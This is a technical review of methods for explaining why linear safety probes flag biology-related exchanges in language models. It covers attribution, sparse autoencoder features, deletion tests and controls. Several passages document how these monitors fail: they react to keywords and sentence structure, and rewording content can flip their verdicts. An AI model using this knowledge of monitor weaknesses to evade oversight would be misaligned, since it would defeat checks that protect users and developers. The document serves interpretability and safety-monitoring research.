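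The comparison probably overstates DePass's advantage somewhat. The direct method used probes trained only on final tokens, and Doda found such probes unreliable at other positions. A probe trained on every position might have done better. The comparison also lacks a control that removes the same number of random words, so part of the improvement may come simply from damaging the false statement. Finally, the test measured the model's answers, whereas an analyst explaining a flag wants to know what happens to the probe's score.

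### Applying these methods to a biology probe

No published study appears to have used any of these methods on a biological-hazard probe. The token maps of He and colleagues show the probe's score at each position, but not which earlier words contributed to it.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work on probes. It traces a linear probe's score back through the model with the model's non-linear parts held fixed. It studies toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness in texts of at most 60 tokens. The method describes the route in terms of internal features and discards the weaker ones, so the features it keeps account for only some of the score.

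*Bergson* (2026), the closest work on biosecurity, estimates which tokens in a model's training data improved its performance on a biosecurity test. Removing the top 10% and retraining the model raised its loss, a measure of error, by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. This identifies what the model learned from, but not which words in a user's message raised a probe's score.

TokenScore looks like the easiest method to try first, since He and colleagues' best biology probes for Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 read attention outputs. To explain a smoothed score, an analyst can calculate the contributions at each recent readout position, weight them by the smoothing weights, and add them up. If TokenScore attributes the score to commas and pronouns, the analyst needs a method that traces it back further.

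DePass does go back further, but its memory use grows quickly. For a 3,000-token exchange in Llama 3.1 8B, storing one component per source token at every position would take about 74 gigabytes for a single layer, at two bytes per number. Hong and colleagues suggest processing the components in groups, which saves memory but takes longer. The analyst can instead treat each of about 30 paragraphs as one component, which needs about 0.7 gigabytes and leaves fewer irrelevant components to share each neuron's output. The analyst can then run DePass again with a separate component for each word in the highest-scoring paragraph and a single component for the rest of the exchange.

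## Finding out what the probe responds to at a highlighted token

Tracing the score at "it" in the home baker's question back to "yeast" doesn't show what the probe responds to. The hidden state at "it" may hold information about the microbe, the plan to use it, the age of the packet and the informal tone, and the probe adds all of this up with one set of weights. Similarly, a flag on a real biology exchange could be due to a pathogen's name, a laboratory procedure, an apparent intention or just a style of writing.

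A simple first check is to measure how well a classifier can do the probe's task from the words alone. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applies this check to probes that detect unsafe requests in general. On XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts share the same alarming words, the best text-only classifier had an AUROC of 0.728, while probes on four models had between 0.878 and 0.931, so the probes were using more than vocabulary. Their lead shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20 on OR-Bench, which other researchers wrote using a different method. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's hard benign prompts, which sound harmful but aren't. The paper concludes that the probes respond to apparent harmfulness.

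That comparison describes a probe's behaviour over a whole dataset. To explain why the probe responds to one highlighted token, the analyst has to split the token's hidden state into interpretable parts.

### Splitting a score into features

The single entries of a hidden state rarely have a clear meaning, probably because a model represents far more concepts than it has entries and stores them as overlapping patterns. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that tries to separate these patterns. Its first half turns the hidden state h into a long list of feature activations, most of them zero. Its second half rebuilds the hidden state from that list:

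ĥ = d₀ + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i, which is never negative, and dᵢ is a fixed vector, the feature's direction. In the standard version, training minimises

|h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the hidden state. The second pushes activations towards zero, so that only a few features describe each token. Researchers then work out what a feature means by reading the texts on which it is most active. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer model. The SAE that Xie and Al-Moubayed used for the larger GPT-2 Small has 32,768 features for a hidden state of 768 numbers.

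Because a linear probe is a weighted sum, its score splits along the same lines:

z = (b + w·d₀) + f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + … + w·e

The vector e = h − ĥ is the part of the hidden state that the SAE does not reconstruct. Each feature contributes its activation times w·dᵢ to the probe's score, where w·dᵢ measures how well the feature's direction lines up with the probe's weights. This split of the score is exact if the SAE and the probe are applied to the same layer of the same model.

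The next table breaks down the probe's score at "it" by feature, for the baker's question and for the same question about paint. The numbers are invented, and features not listed contribute nothing.

| Part | Activation with "yeast" | w·d | Contribution with "yeast" | Contribution with "paint" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| Microbes in food | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Whether a product is still usable | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
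| Informal questions | 4.0 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Remainder | | | 1.1 | −0.5 |
| Token score | | | 0.9 | −3.7 |

The feature for informal questions is the most active but adds only 0.2 to the probe's score, so a list of the most active features would be misleading. The microbe feature accounts for 3.0 points of the 4.6-point difference in score between the two texts. The other 1.6 points, about a third of the difference, come from the remainder and can't be attributed to a named feature.

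An SAE can reconstruct nearly all of a hidden state and still leave a gap like this, because its training minimises the error over the whole vector, while the probe uses only one direction. The analyst should therefore check w·e at the highlighted token rather than rely on the SAE's overall accuracy.

### An early study on bioweapons prompts

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained new classifiers on feature activations to separate harmful prompts about bioweapons from harmless ones, then compared them with probes trained on the hidden states. They used an 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet, for which they had an SAE with a million features. The training prompts were all synthetic, while the test data included several synthetic sets and one "human" set. The researchers present the results as preliminary.

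On the synthetic sets, the feature classifiers did best when they used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, matching or slightly beating the probes on hidden states. On the human set, using only the last token worked better in the 18-layer model, and in Sonnet the probes on hidden states did slightly better than the feature classifiers. The researchers suspect that taking the highest activation overfits to synthetic text because it gives the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt.

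The feature classifier outperformed the probe on hidden states more clearly on a synthetic set converted into other languages and formats, with an AUROC of 0.96 against 0.90. The probe labelled a harmless question about complications after pneumonia differently depending on whether it was written in full spelling or text-message shorthand, so it was responding partly to style. The feature classifier labelled both versions harmless.

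The study's most useful result for explaining flags is that the classifier had learned to use a feature unrelated to whether a prompt is harmful. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues looked up the texts that activated the most heavily weighted features and found that one responded to instructions about academic formatting. This feature was active in 10% to 15% of the examples in three synthetic sets, mostly in just one of the two classes, so the classifier had learned to use it to tell them apart. When the researchers removed the feature and retrained, performance dropped on several synthetic sets and stayed the same on the human set, which is what one would expect if the pattern came from the way the synthetic prompts were written.

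A token map of one exchange could hardly have revealed this, though it might have highlighted a few formatting words. A feature, however, can be identified across texts, so the researchers could count how often it appeared in each class.

They also trained decision trees on the features, which classify a prompt through a short series of yes-or-no questions. A simplified tree uses only three features. One responds to mentions of dangerous pathogens, and the other two respond to practical steps in handling them. The tree can therefore distinguish naming a pathogen from describing a procedure, which a single probe score can't do. However, the trees were less accurate than the weighted sums.

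A classifier trained only on the SAE's remainder performed about as well as one trained on the features. The researchers didn't investigate further, but they suggest that the penalty on activations makes them too small, which leaves a little of every feature in the remainder. In the yeast example, if the microbe feature's activation should have been 3.75 instead of 3.0, then 0.75 of the 1.1 points in the remainder would belong to that feature. A large remainder therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the probe responds to something the SAE missed entirely.

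### Do high-ranking features affect the model?

Subtracting a feature's component from the hidden state lowers a linear probe's score by exactly the amount that feature contributed, but it doesn't show whether the feature affects what the language model writes. Xie and Al-Moubayed tested that on film reviews. They trained a linear sentiment probe on SAE features from GPT-2 Small and ranked the features by SHAP. Then they increased the activations of 116 features one at a time and measured how much each increase shifted the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

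| Ranking | Correlation with size of shift | Correlation with direction of shift |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Probe weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |

SHAP values modestly predicted which features had an effect, but not whether the effect was positive or negative. The probe's weights did roughly the reverse, predicting the direction of an effect better than which features had one. These rankings average over many sentences. In a further test on individual sentences, counting only active features, each sentence's own SHAP values predicted direction better than the averages did in 88% of cases, although the correlation was still only 0.144. It therefore makes sense to calculate contributions at the highlighted token instead of reusing a general list of important features.

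In another test, Xie and Al-Moubayed added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence or deleted a sentence's only sentiment word. They then checked whether SHAP and similar methods could identify the features whose activation had changed. The AUROC was 0.792 for insertions and 0.520, close to chance, for deletions. A list of contributions may therefore not show that a score is high because something is absent.

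GPT-2 Small is very small by current standards, and sentiment is a simple property, so these figures may not carry over to a biology probe on a larger model.

### Comparing biology refusals with internal features

Feature names can also be wrong. *BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, 2026), a weekend hackathon project, compared small models' responses to biology prompts with the features active inside them. Five models answered or refused 75 prompts, ranging from harmless biology to topics close to a hazard. For two Gemma models, DeLeeuw also sorted SAE features into five categories: biology, hazard vocabulary, refusal, hedging and signs of deception.

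A follow-up on Gemma 2 used 100 prompts at each level. The last column counts the prompts on which "refusal" features were active even though the model complied.

| Prompts | Answered | "Refusal" features active despite an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless biology | 84 | 82 |
| Dual-use biology | 76 | 76 |
| Close to a hazard | 33 | 33 |

DeLeeuw suggests that these features may detect biology rather than hazard, but they might simply be active whenever the model answers anything. They seem to have been active in practically every answer at all three levels, and the comparison includes no prompts from outside biology.

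DeLeeuw also calculates a score for the mismatch between a response and the features behind it:

D = 1 − cos(f, Tᵀs)

Here f holds the strengths of the five categories, s is a label for the response, such as "comply" or "refuse", and T is a matrix that translates between the two. On Gemma 4, the 59 answers averaged 0.896 and the 16 refusals 0.249, with no overlap. However, this gap may come mostly from the labels. The formula includes the label, so answers and refusals would get different scores even if the features never changed. The standard deviations within the two groups were only 0.001 and 0.004, which suggests that the features hardly changed.

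The paper describes other limits. DeLeeuw chose the features by a statistical difference between prompt levels, and many of the top ones encoded general technical or governance vocabulary. The matrix T was fitted to the same 75 prompts it was tested on, and a version fitted to differently worded prompts reversed the order of the levels. The feature results cover only the Gemma family. Anyone labelling features for a biology probe should at least check them on harmless biology text and on text unrelated to biology.

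### Neurons as ready-made features

Unlike an SAE, the neurons in a model's own MLPs require no extra training and leave no remainder. As in the DePass calculation, neuron k adds its activation gₖ times a fixed vector uₖ to the residual stream, so it contributes gₖ(w·uₖ) to the score of a probe that reads the residual stream. In a model like Llama 3.1 8B, the contributions of the neurons, the attention outputs and the token's own embedding add up to z − b. The first 20 layers have about 287,000 neurons, so an analyst would look only at the largest contributions.

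Many researchers had given up on interpreting individual neurons because a single neuron often activates on several unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue for looking at what a neuron adds as well as when it activates. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the Gospel of John. In both cases it adds "John", but an automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention the name. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is encouraging for explaining a probe, because a neuron can affect the probe's score only through what it adds.

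Their companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tests whether neurons can detect harmful text without labelled examples. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked the neurons. The selection used the passages that activated each neuron most, automated descriptions of the neurons, and readouts of what they add. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They are therefore more promising for explaining a trained probe than for replacing it.

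### Describing a hidden state in words

Features and neurons both leave the analyst with a list of parts to interpret. A natural language autoencoder instead produces a written description of a hidden state. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the language model. The first, the verbaliser, receives a single hidden state and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the hidden state. Training rewards the pair for a small error, which the researchers report as the fraction of variance explained:

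FVE = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

Here ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average hidden state. Always guessing the average gives a score of 0, and a perfect reconstruction gives 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the researchers checked them in several ways. Scores on five tests of information that the hidden states should contain improved during training, although one classification score rose only from 83% to 86%. When the researchers reworded descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, the reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the descriptions don't seem to rely on a hidden code. The descriptions also agreed well with the SAE features active at the same tokens.

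In another check, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a carrot, and the description at the end of the first line suggested that it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's hidden state. When the added difference was large enough, the model switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

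The descriptions often get details wrong. For a text about Korean historical records, one included the name of a chronicle that the text doesn't mention. General themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and so were claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens. So at a token highlighted by a biology probe, "laboratory procedures" would deserve more trust than the name of a particular organism, which the analyst can check against the text. Reading the descriptions at several tokens around the peak would also be sensible.

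Even an accurate description doesn't show which of its claims raised the probe's score. To find out, the analyst could run the description through the reconstructor and apply the probe to the result. The probe has to read the layer that the autoencoder was trained on. The autoencoder also scales every hidden state to length 1, so the analyst has to undo the scaling before applying the probe. Suppose the original score is 2.4 and the reconstruction scores 2.0. If deleting a sentence about fermentation from the description lowers the reconstruction's score to 0.3, while deleting one about the informal tone only lowers it to 1.9, the probe is probably responding to fermentation.

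Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar test using the reconstruction error. Deleting true claims raised the error more on average than deleting false ones, but the results for single claims were noisy, so the analyst would need to repeat the test with several descriptions of the same token. If the reconstruction from the full description already scores far below 2.4, it has lost whatever the probe was responding to, and the description can't explain the flag.

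## Testing whether the highlighted words caused the flag

Attribution methods, feature splits and written descriptions all produce a hypothesis about what raised a score. An analyst can test it by editing the text and running the model and the probe again. If the highlighted words were responsible, removing them should lower the score, and removing the rest of the text should leave it high.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

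DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, define a measure for each of these expectations. If S is the score, x the full text and R the highlighted words, then

comprehensiveness = S(x) − S(x without R)

sufficiency = S(x) − S(R alone)

High comprehensiveness means the score depends heavily on the highlighted words. Sufficiency is best near zero, which means the highlighted words alone produce nearly the same score as the full message. Suppose a flagged message scores 1.4. It scores −0.9 without its highlighted words and 1.1 with only those words. Its comprehensiveness is 1.4 − (−0.9) = 2.3, and its sufficiency is 1.4 − 1.1 = 0.3.

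DeYoung and colleagues define S as the classifier's probability. For a probe, the raw score works better because probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1. When the goal is to explain a flag, S should also be the smoothed and pooled score that the deployed system compares with its threshold.

Both measures depend on how many words the analyst removes. DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn, average the results, and repeat this with random rankings. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, they tested LIME, which ranks words by fitting a simple model to many altered copies of the text. Removing LIME's top words lowered the classifier's probability by 0.212 on average. Removing the words with the highest attention weights lowered it by 0.037, barely more than the 0.034 for random words.

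A map that looks sensible can still do badly on a deletion test. On film reviews, attention weights matched the passages people marked better than LIME or gradients did, but had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three. Even the marked passages may score poorly, since *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) warns that similarity to human choices may not lead to high comprehensiveness or sufficiency. Biologists' markings can therefore show whether a probe responds to the right material, but they can't replace a deletion test.

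### A deletion test with a random control

Deleting almost any five words changes a probe's score a little, so a drop needs something to compare it with. Take a 60-word message in which a novelist asks for help naming an invented fever. The probe scores it 1.4, the threshold is 0, and an attribution method has picked out five words. The test has four steps:

1. Run the unchanged message again and check that it still scores 1.4.
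2. Remove the five words and record the drop.
3. Remove a random set of five words instead, record the drop, and repeat with 200 different sets.
4. Count the random sets that lower the score at least as much as the highlighted words do.

If k of n random sets do at least as well, the chance of a random choice matching the highlighted words is about (k + 1)/(n + 1). These invented results compare three ways of drawing the random sets:

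| Words removed | Average drop | Sets out of 200 with a drop of 2.3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| The five highlighted words | 2.3 | |
| Random words | 0.3 | 3 |
| Random nouns, verbs and adjectives | 0.9 | 18 |
| Random words from the same sentences | 1.6 | 46 |

Randomly chosen words have a 2% chance (4/201) of affecting the score at least as much as the five highlighted words. But many random words are "the" or "of", which carry little meaning. The chance rises to 9% for other content words and to 23% for words from the same sentences. The test supports the claim that those sentences raised the score, but it gives only weak evidence that the five highlighted words mattered more than their neighbours.

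The same thing happened in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, which deleted up to 15% of the user's words from unsafe conversations. When the paper's method chose the words, 48.4% of the verdicts from the paper's own detector changed from unsafe to safe. When the method chose only the conversation turns and words within them were deleted at random, 44.0% changed, so most of the effect came from finding the right turn.

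The paper also compared the method's word choices with a list of alarming words, using another dataset and a separate safety classifier, Llama Guard. Deleting the words the method chose changed 50.6% of unsafe verdicts, compared with 17.7% for random words and only 7.2% for words chosen using the list. An analyst who relies on intuition about which words sound dangerous could therefore do worse than one who picks words at random.

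A stricter comparison uses the best random set instead of the average one. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gave random search the same computing budget as other methods, including LIME and integrated gradients. Only the paper's own search method consistently beat random search. In the example above, 3 of the 200 random sets did at least as well as the highlighted words, and the analyst should look at what those sets have in common.

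### Why deletion can mislead

Deleting words often leaves broken text, such as "I need a name for the in my novel". Text like this is rare in the training data of both the language model and the probe, so the score may change because the text is odd.

Hase and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier trained on single words, each labelled as positive or negative. To explain a prediction, the analyst replaces the word with a mask token, a placeholder for missing text. That token never appeared in the training data, so the classifier's response to it depends largely on the classifier's starting weights and settings rather than on anything learned from the data. The measured importance of every word depends on that arbitrary response.

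Their remedy was to add, for each training example, a copy with the same label that kept only 5% to 50% of the tokens, chosen at random. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points and made the classifiers much more robust to missing words. A probe developer could do the same with little compute, but the resulting explanations would apply to the new probe, not the original, and the underlying language model would still be processing unfamiliar text.

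In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) address this by training the language model itself on masked text, so that a missing word is a normal input. That isn't an option when explaining a flag from a model already in use.

Words can also substitute for one another, like "yeast" and "dough" in the earlier example, or depend on one another, like "eat" and "yeast". In this invented example, words A and B together add 4 to a score. Either word alone adds the full 4 in the left column, while both are needed to add anything in the right column.

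| Change to the text | Drop if either word is enough | Drop if both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Remove A | 0 | 4 |
| Remove B | 0 | 4 |
| Remove both | 4 | 4 |
| Keep only A | 0 | 4 |

The analyst can detect both cases by computing

interaction = drop without both − drop without A − drop without B

This is +4 for the substitutes, −4 for the dependent words, and 0 for words that act separately. If the highlighted words are sufficient but removing them barely lowers the score, other words probably provide the same evidence.

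Finally, deletion shifts the later words, so a smoothing window covers different text and the peak can change even if no token score does.

Highlighted words sometimes fail this test. In *Behind the [MASK]*, Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026) used integrated gradients on a model that detects dementia from speech transcripts. They found the words that seemed to support a dementia prediction, masked them, and then restored them. Restoring the top half should have raised the predicted probability of dementia, but it lowered it by 0.09. The same step raised the probability by 0.12 for an ordinary classifier trained on the same data. The researchers caution that masking half of a transcript may distort the result, although restoring only the top 5% also lowered the probability slightly.

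### Masking, neutral replacement and minimal pairs

Replacing words avoids some of these problems. The next table shows several changes to one harmless sentence, "I need a name for the deadly fever in my novel." The scores are invented.

| Change | Text in place of "deadly fever" | Score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | deadly fever | 1.4 | |
| Deletion | (nothing) | −0.2 | 1.6 |
| Masking | two placeholder tokens | 0.3 | 1.1 |
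| Neutral replacement | seaside village | −2.9 | 4.3 |
| Minimal pair | deadly dragon | −2.1 | 3.5 |
| Minimal pair | mild fever | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Masking keeps every later word in its original position, but most chat models have no placeholder they learned to treat as missing text. One can instead replace the token's embedding with zeros or stop later positions from attending to it. Hase and colleagues found that some replacements are less unusual to a classifier than others, but that training on damaged text helped much more than choosing the best replacement.

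Neutral replacement produces a normal sentence. The score drops by 4.3, much more than with deletion, perhaps because the broken sentences left by deletion score fairly high themselves. But "seaside village" removes both the disease and the danger, so the result doesn't show which mattered.

A minimal pair changes only the disease or only the danger. Replacing "fever" with "dragon" keeps the danger and lowers the score by 3.5, while replacing "deadly" with "mild" keeps the disease and lowers it by 0.8, so this probe responds mainly to the disease. Each drop also depends on the replacement, since "dragon" might itself raise or lower the score. The analyst should therefore average the drops over several replacements, such as "comet" and "festival".

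If both sentences have the same number of tokens, the analyst can compare them position by position. For a linear probe, the difference in score at one position splits exactly among the entries of the hidden state, a property that *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) uses for matched pairs:

z₁ − z₂ = Σ wᵢ(h₁ᵢ − h₂ᵢ)

The constant b cancels, along with everything the two hidden states share. The analyst can then decompose the difference into sparse autoencoder features, as in the comparison of yeast and paint.

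In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested probes for harmful requests in general. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of test prompts with harmless content but keep the sentence structure, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes had recognised at least 98.6% of the original harmful prompts, but they correctly classified only 8% to 37% of the harmless versions, depending on the model and dataset, and flagged the rest. After GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions, the probes' accuracy on them rose to between 83% and 100%.

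So the probes were responding strongly to sentence structure. This may be because the harmless half of their training data came from general instruction collections written in a different style. A biology probe trained on harmless and harmful requests in the same style might not have this weakness, but a developer would have to check.

Varying both topic and style makes it easier to separate their effects. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* used a two-by-two design to study probes that supposedly detect whether a model is being tested, and found that they mostly responded to the format of benchmark questions. For the novelist's message, the analyst would write four versions, asking about a fever and about a dragon, each as a casual question and as a formal list of requirements. If the score rises with the list format and not with the fever, the highlighted disease name is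 a poor explanation for the flag.

### Controls on the probe itself

A deletion test can show that the word "fever" raised the score, but not whether the probe uses anything beyond the word itself. Four comparisons help determine this, though each has a different limitation.

A bag-of-words classifier uses only how often each word occurs, not word order or context. It should use the same training and test exchanges as the probe, and the analyst should try several versions. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, the text-only AUROC of 0.728 on XSTest came from a classifier using short sequences of characters. A classifier using single words reached only 0.679, and one using only the prompt's length reached 0.508, which is close to chance, so length didn't predict the label. Comparing the probe with the single-word version alone would have exaggerated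 the probe's advantage.

The paper also put safe and unsafe prompts that share the same alarming words in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise a classifier could apply what it learned about the words in one prompt to the other. On easier data, a simple word-count classifier may nearly match a probe. Wang and colleagues found that such classifiers mostly exceeded 95% accuracy on data where probes exceeded 98%.

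An input-embedding probe reads each token's embedding, which holds no information about the other tokens. The analyst should average the embeddings over the whole text, since the last embedding describes only the last token. If this probe does as well as the deployed one, classifying the test data doesn't require any of the model's processing. Wang and colleagues found that probes on first-layer hidden states reached 94% to 98% accuracy, compared with over 99% for the last layer. Probes at both depths did badly on new harmful prompts.

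A random-direction control, which replaces the probe's weights with random numbers, is most useful for checking a token map. If a comma gets extreme scores from both the probe and random directions, its hidden state may just have unusually large entries. A direction learned from an irrelevant label is often a better control, because it lies in a part of the space that the model uses. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* built 38 such directions, using labels such as whether a prompt begins with "How" or is longer than the median, to check whether the harm direction changed unusually when developers retrained a model. The same directions would also work as controls for token maps.

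The last control trains the probe on shuffled labels. The probe's AUROC on correctly labelled test data should be close to 0.5. In the dementia study, shuffling lowered a probe's macro-F1, an accuracy measure that counts both classes equally, from 0.80 to 0.47. The control can catch errors such as test examples leaking into the training data. It can't show whether the probe is only detecting keywords, because shuffling also breaks the link between labels and keywords.

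### Harm probes on an almost untrained model

Maruyama and Pace applied harm probes to 39 saved versions of the open model Olmo 3 7B, from the start of training to the finished chat model. They used harmful prompts in seven categories, such as violence and financial crime, with 1,000 per category for training and up to 150 for testing. For each category, the probe's direction ran from the average hidden state of harmless prompts to that of harmful ones. LessWrong's moderation system rejected their post under its rule against AI-written text, not because of the experiment itself.

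The probe's AUROC was about 0.9 or higher from the earliest versions of the model onward, including near initialisation, when the weights are still close to random. The researchers had expected it to rise as the model learned. A model with near-random weights can't understand harm, so the probe must have used something simpler.

Vocabulary is the likely explanation, and some simplified arithmetic shows how it would work. At initialisation, every token k has its own random vector eₖ. In 4,096 dimensions, two random vectors are nearly at right angles, with a typical cosine of about 0.016. Suppose a text's hidden state is just the average of its token vectors. If token k makes up a share pₖ of harmful text and qₖ of harmless text, the direction between the two averages is

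w = Σ (pₖ − qₖ)eₖ

For a new text in which token k has share fₖ, the score is approximately

w·h ≈ c × Σ (pₖ − qₖ)fₖ

where c is the squared length of a token vector. This is a bag-of-words classifier. It adds points for words that are more common in harmful text and subtracts points for words that are more common in harmless text.

Maruyama and Pace then had a language model reword the test prompts without changing their meaning. AUROC for the early versions fell to between 0.6 and 0.8, then rose over training to high values in the finished model. The reworded test could therefore partly distinguish a probe that responds to meaning from one that counts keywords, which the original test couldn't do. Some of the remaining signal may come from sentence structure. On the prompts from Wang and colleagues that differed only in harmful content, the untrained model scored close to chance, at 0.5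 to 0.7.

The shuffled-label control had an average AUROC of 0.512 over 20 runs, near chance as expected, but single runs on later versions of the model varied surprisingly widely. When hidden states are well organised, even random labels can line up with a real difference between the classes. An analyst should therefore run this control many times and report the range.

Studies of finished models also find that probes rely on explicit wording. Boxo and colleagues removed the textual evidence of the behaviour a probe was meant to detect, and AUROC fell by 10 to 30 points. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that removing the most predictive words lowered the AUROC of probes for malicious requests from 1.0 to below 0.10.

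An AUROC that far below chance means that the probe ranked nearly every harmful prompt below nearly every harmless one, so the edited prompts still differed in a way that the probe could detect. The editing may have introduced a new difference while removing the old one. The result is strong evidence that the highlighted words affected the probe's scores, but it doesn't show that the probe responded only to those words.

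### Equally accurate probes with different token maps

Two probes can agree on every exchange and still highlight different words. Suppose a mean probe learns to recognise conversations about baking, and "flour" and "oven" always appear together in the training texts. These are invented scores from two such probes:

| Token | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| flour | 3 | −1 |
| oven | −1 | 3 |
| Exchange score (mean) | 1 | 1 |

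Both probes fit the exchange labels equally well, so training doesn't favor either. Adding a vector v to the weights changes the score of a token with hidden state h by v·h. If these changes average to zero within each training exchange, the exchange scores stay the same but the token map changes. Such a v always exists when there are fewer training exchanges than entries in the hidden state. With 70,000 exchanges, there may be no exact solution, but many directions can still have little effect on the exchange scores.

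This also happens with models other than probes. Madsen and colleagues point out that models with indistinguishable accuracy can produce contradictory attributions for the same input. In the dementia study, researchers trained the same model from five random starting points. The word "cookies", from the picture that participants were describing, had an average attribution of 0.11 towards dementia, with a standard deviation of 0.19 across the five models, so even the direction of the word's effect was uncertain.

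Retraining a linear probe on the same data is a poor test of stability. Standard logistic regression has a single best solution, so it returns nearly the same weights each time. The analyst needs to change the data:

1. Draw a new training set of the original size at random from the original exchanges, allowing repeats. On average it will contain about 63% of the distinct exchanges.
2. Treat all variants of one prompt, such as its translations, as a single unit, so that they enter or leave the training set together.
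3. Train a probe with the same layer, pooling rule and settings, and repeat the process about 20 times.
4. Check that the probes have similar log-space AUROCs and that they also flag the exchange in question.
5. Score the exchange with each probe and count how often each word ranks among the top five.

For the novelist's message, the results might look like this:

| Word | Rank in the deployed probe's map | Times in the top five, out of 20 |
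|---|---|---|
| fever | 1 | 20 |
| deadly | 2 | 17 |
| name | 3 | 6 |
| spreads | 4 | 15 |
| novel | 5 | 4 |

"Fever", "deadly" and "spreads" are stable across the probes, while "name" and "novel" probably reflect which exchanges happened to be in the training set. Ranks are better than raw scores for this comparison because the probes may use different scales.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* resampled its test set 1,000 times to estimate the uncertainty in its AUROCs. This procedure would not show how stable a token map is, because the probe stayed the same throughout.

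The map can be wrong even when the 20 probes agree. If harmful training prompts mention fevers too often, for example, every resampled probe will learn to score fevers too highly. When the probes disagree about "name", the deployed probe's map may still be right, because the word may really have raised that probe's score. But a developer shouldn't assume that any good biology probe would react to it.

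### Three claims that need different evidence

Showing that the highlighted words raised the probe's score on one text does not show that the probe detects hazard, which depends on its behaviour across many texts. It also does not show that the language model uses the information the probe detects, which is a claim about the model rather than the probe.

To show that certain words raised the score, an analyst needs a drop that clearly exceeds the drops from matched random sets. A similar result with natural replacements would rule out broken text as the cause. If an attribution method supplied the words, its numbers should also predict the measured change. Madsen and colleagues make this a formal condition, in which the observed change Δ and the predicted change Δ̂ must differ by no more than a chosen tolerance ξ:

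|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

If the contributions of the five words add up to 2.5 and removing them lowers the score by 2.3, the attribution passes with a tolerance of 0.5.

None of this shows that the probe detects hazard, because a probe that only counted the word "fever" would also pass the deletion test. Testing for hazard detection requires many reliably labeled exchanges from more than one source, including harmless and harmful ones that share vocabulary and style. The probe should clearly outperform the bag-of-words and input-embedding controls on them. The threshold needs testing too. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* set thresholds that caught 90% of unsafe prompts in XSTest, but they caught only 19% to 34% of toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

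Whether the language model uses the information is a separate question, because a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. A model can also use information that the probe misses. When Wang and colleagues asked models directly whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time, including on datasets where the probes had failed.

Testing whether the model uses a probe's direction requires changing the model's hidden states and observing what it does. *a necessity check for linear safety probes* distinguishes three things researchers can do with a direction: detect a behaviour, steer the model by adding the direction to its hidden states, and remove the direction. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at another. Maruyama and Pace took directions from versions of Olmo saved during training, added them to the finished model's hidden states,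 and measured how often it refused requests. The directions from the earliest versions had AUROCs of about 0.9 but didn't reliably control refusals, while those from later versions had more predictable effects.

Steering can show that a direction influences the model, but not that the model normally relies on it. Removing the direction tests that reliance more directly. For the novelist's message, the analyst could remove the probe's direction from the hidden states and ask the model whether the message is about an illness or a dragon. If the model now answers incorrectly, but still answers correctly when control directions are removed instead, it was probably using the information in the probe's direction. If it answers correctly without the probe's direction, the result is inconclusive, because the model may hold the same information in another direction or recover it in a later layer.

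## Diagnosing false alarms on harmless biology

The best-documented fault in biological-hazard probes is that they flag harmless text containing alarming words. He et al. built a test set to measure this fault and published token maps of several examples. Their results also show that some false alarms have other causes and need different fixes.

### The keyword test set

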